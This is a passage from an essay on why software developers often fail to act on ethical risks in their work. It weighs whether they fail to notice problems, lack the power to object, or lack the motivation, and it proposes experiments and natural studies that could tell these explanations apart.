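Graduates may do nothing about a risk because nobody taught them to recognise or respond to it. Or they may know what is wrong but lack the security or authority to act.

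Some evidence supports the first explanation. *The ethical agency of AI developers* (2023) reports interviews with 40 developers, who had some authority to intervene on ethical grounds but often did not realise how many ethical decisions they were making. More power would do little for developers who don't notice these decisions. In the job survey, more than a third of the answers about companies' conduct showed that students had not known about it.

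The second explanation fits both the engineers who proposed workable fixes and met with threats or refusals, and the students who said they could not afford to be selective. The link described earlier between confidence and having acted at work fits either explanation, since people may feel confident because of a course or because their job is secure.

IT Brew's *What to do when faced with a moral dilemma as a developer* (2026) reports similarly mixed evidence from a survey of 421 developers by researchers at the University of Oslo and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. More than half had regretted the social impact of a project at their current company, so many developers recognise problems, though perhaps only afterwards. But 74% said they would build a feature that would restrict people's freedoms, such as a security tool for watching citizens. The researchers warned that resisting such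 tasks could be "career-limiting", though some of the 74% may have thought the feature was justified.

Neither explanation covers people who understand the problem and could afford to object but prefer the money. In Rest's terms, they lack motivation. Several of the Colorado students seemed to expect that they would prefer the money too, and one imagined taking $400,000 a year from Facebook for a couple of years and then retiring.

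I find the evidence for weak power more convincing among people who already have a concern, because they describe specific obstacles that a better course would not have removed. It is much less clear how many people never notice a problem, and that number could change which explanation matters more overall.

An experiment inside a large company could separate failing to notice a problem from failing to raise it. Researchers could leave an important safety test out of a realistic project plan, then have 100 randomly chosen developers review the plan anonymously and another 100 discuss it in ordinary meetings with their managers. The groups need to be separate because writing the problem down could prompt someone to raise it later. If 20 people mention the missing test anonymously and about 15 raise it in meetings, the main failure is that developers don't notice the problem. If 80 mention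 it anonymously and only 15 raise it in meetings, most developers can see the problem but don't say so.

The researchers could then randomly choose some teams to be offered training in how to spot such gaps and rehearse an objection, and others to get a reporting channel that protects their identity. If training increased objections without the channel, weak teaching would be part of the explanation. If training produced more anonymous comments but no more objections in meetings, while the channel produced many more reports, fear of the consequences would be the more likely cause. People who noticed the gap but stayed silent when reporting was safe might not care enough, or might doubt that anyone would act on a report.

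Researchers could study changes in people's circumstances instead of running an experiment. For example, they could follow engineers on work visas and see whether they raise more concerns after gaining permanent residency, which makes losing a job less risky without changing what they know about ethics. They would need to compare them with engineers who already had permanent residency, because people also gain seniority and experience while they wait.
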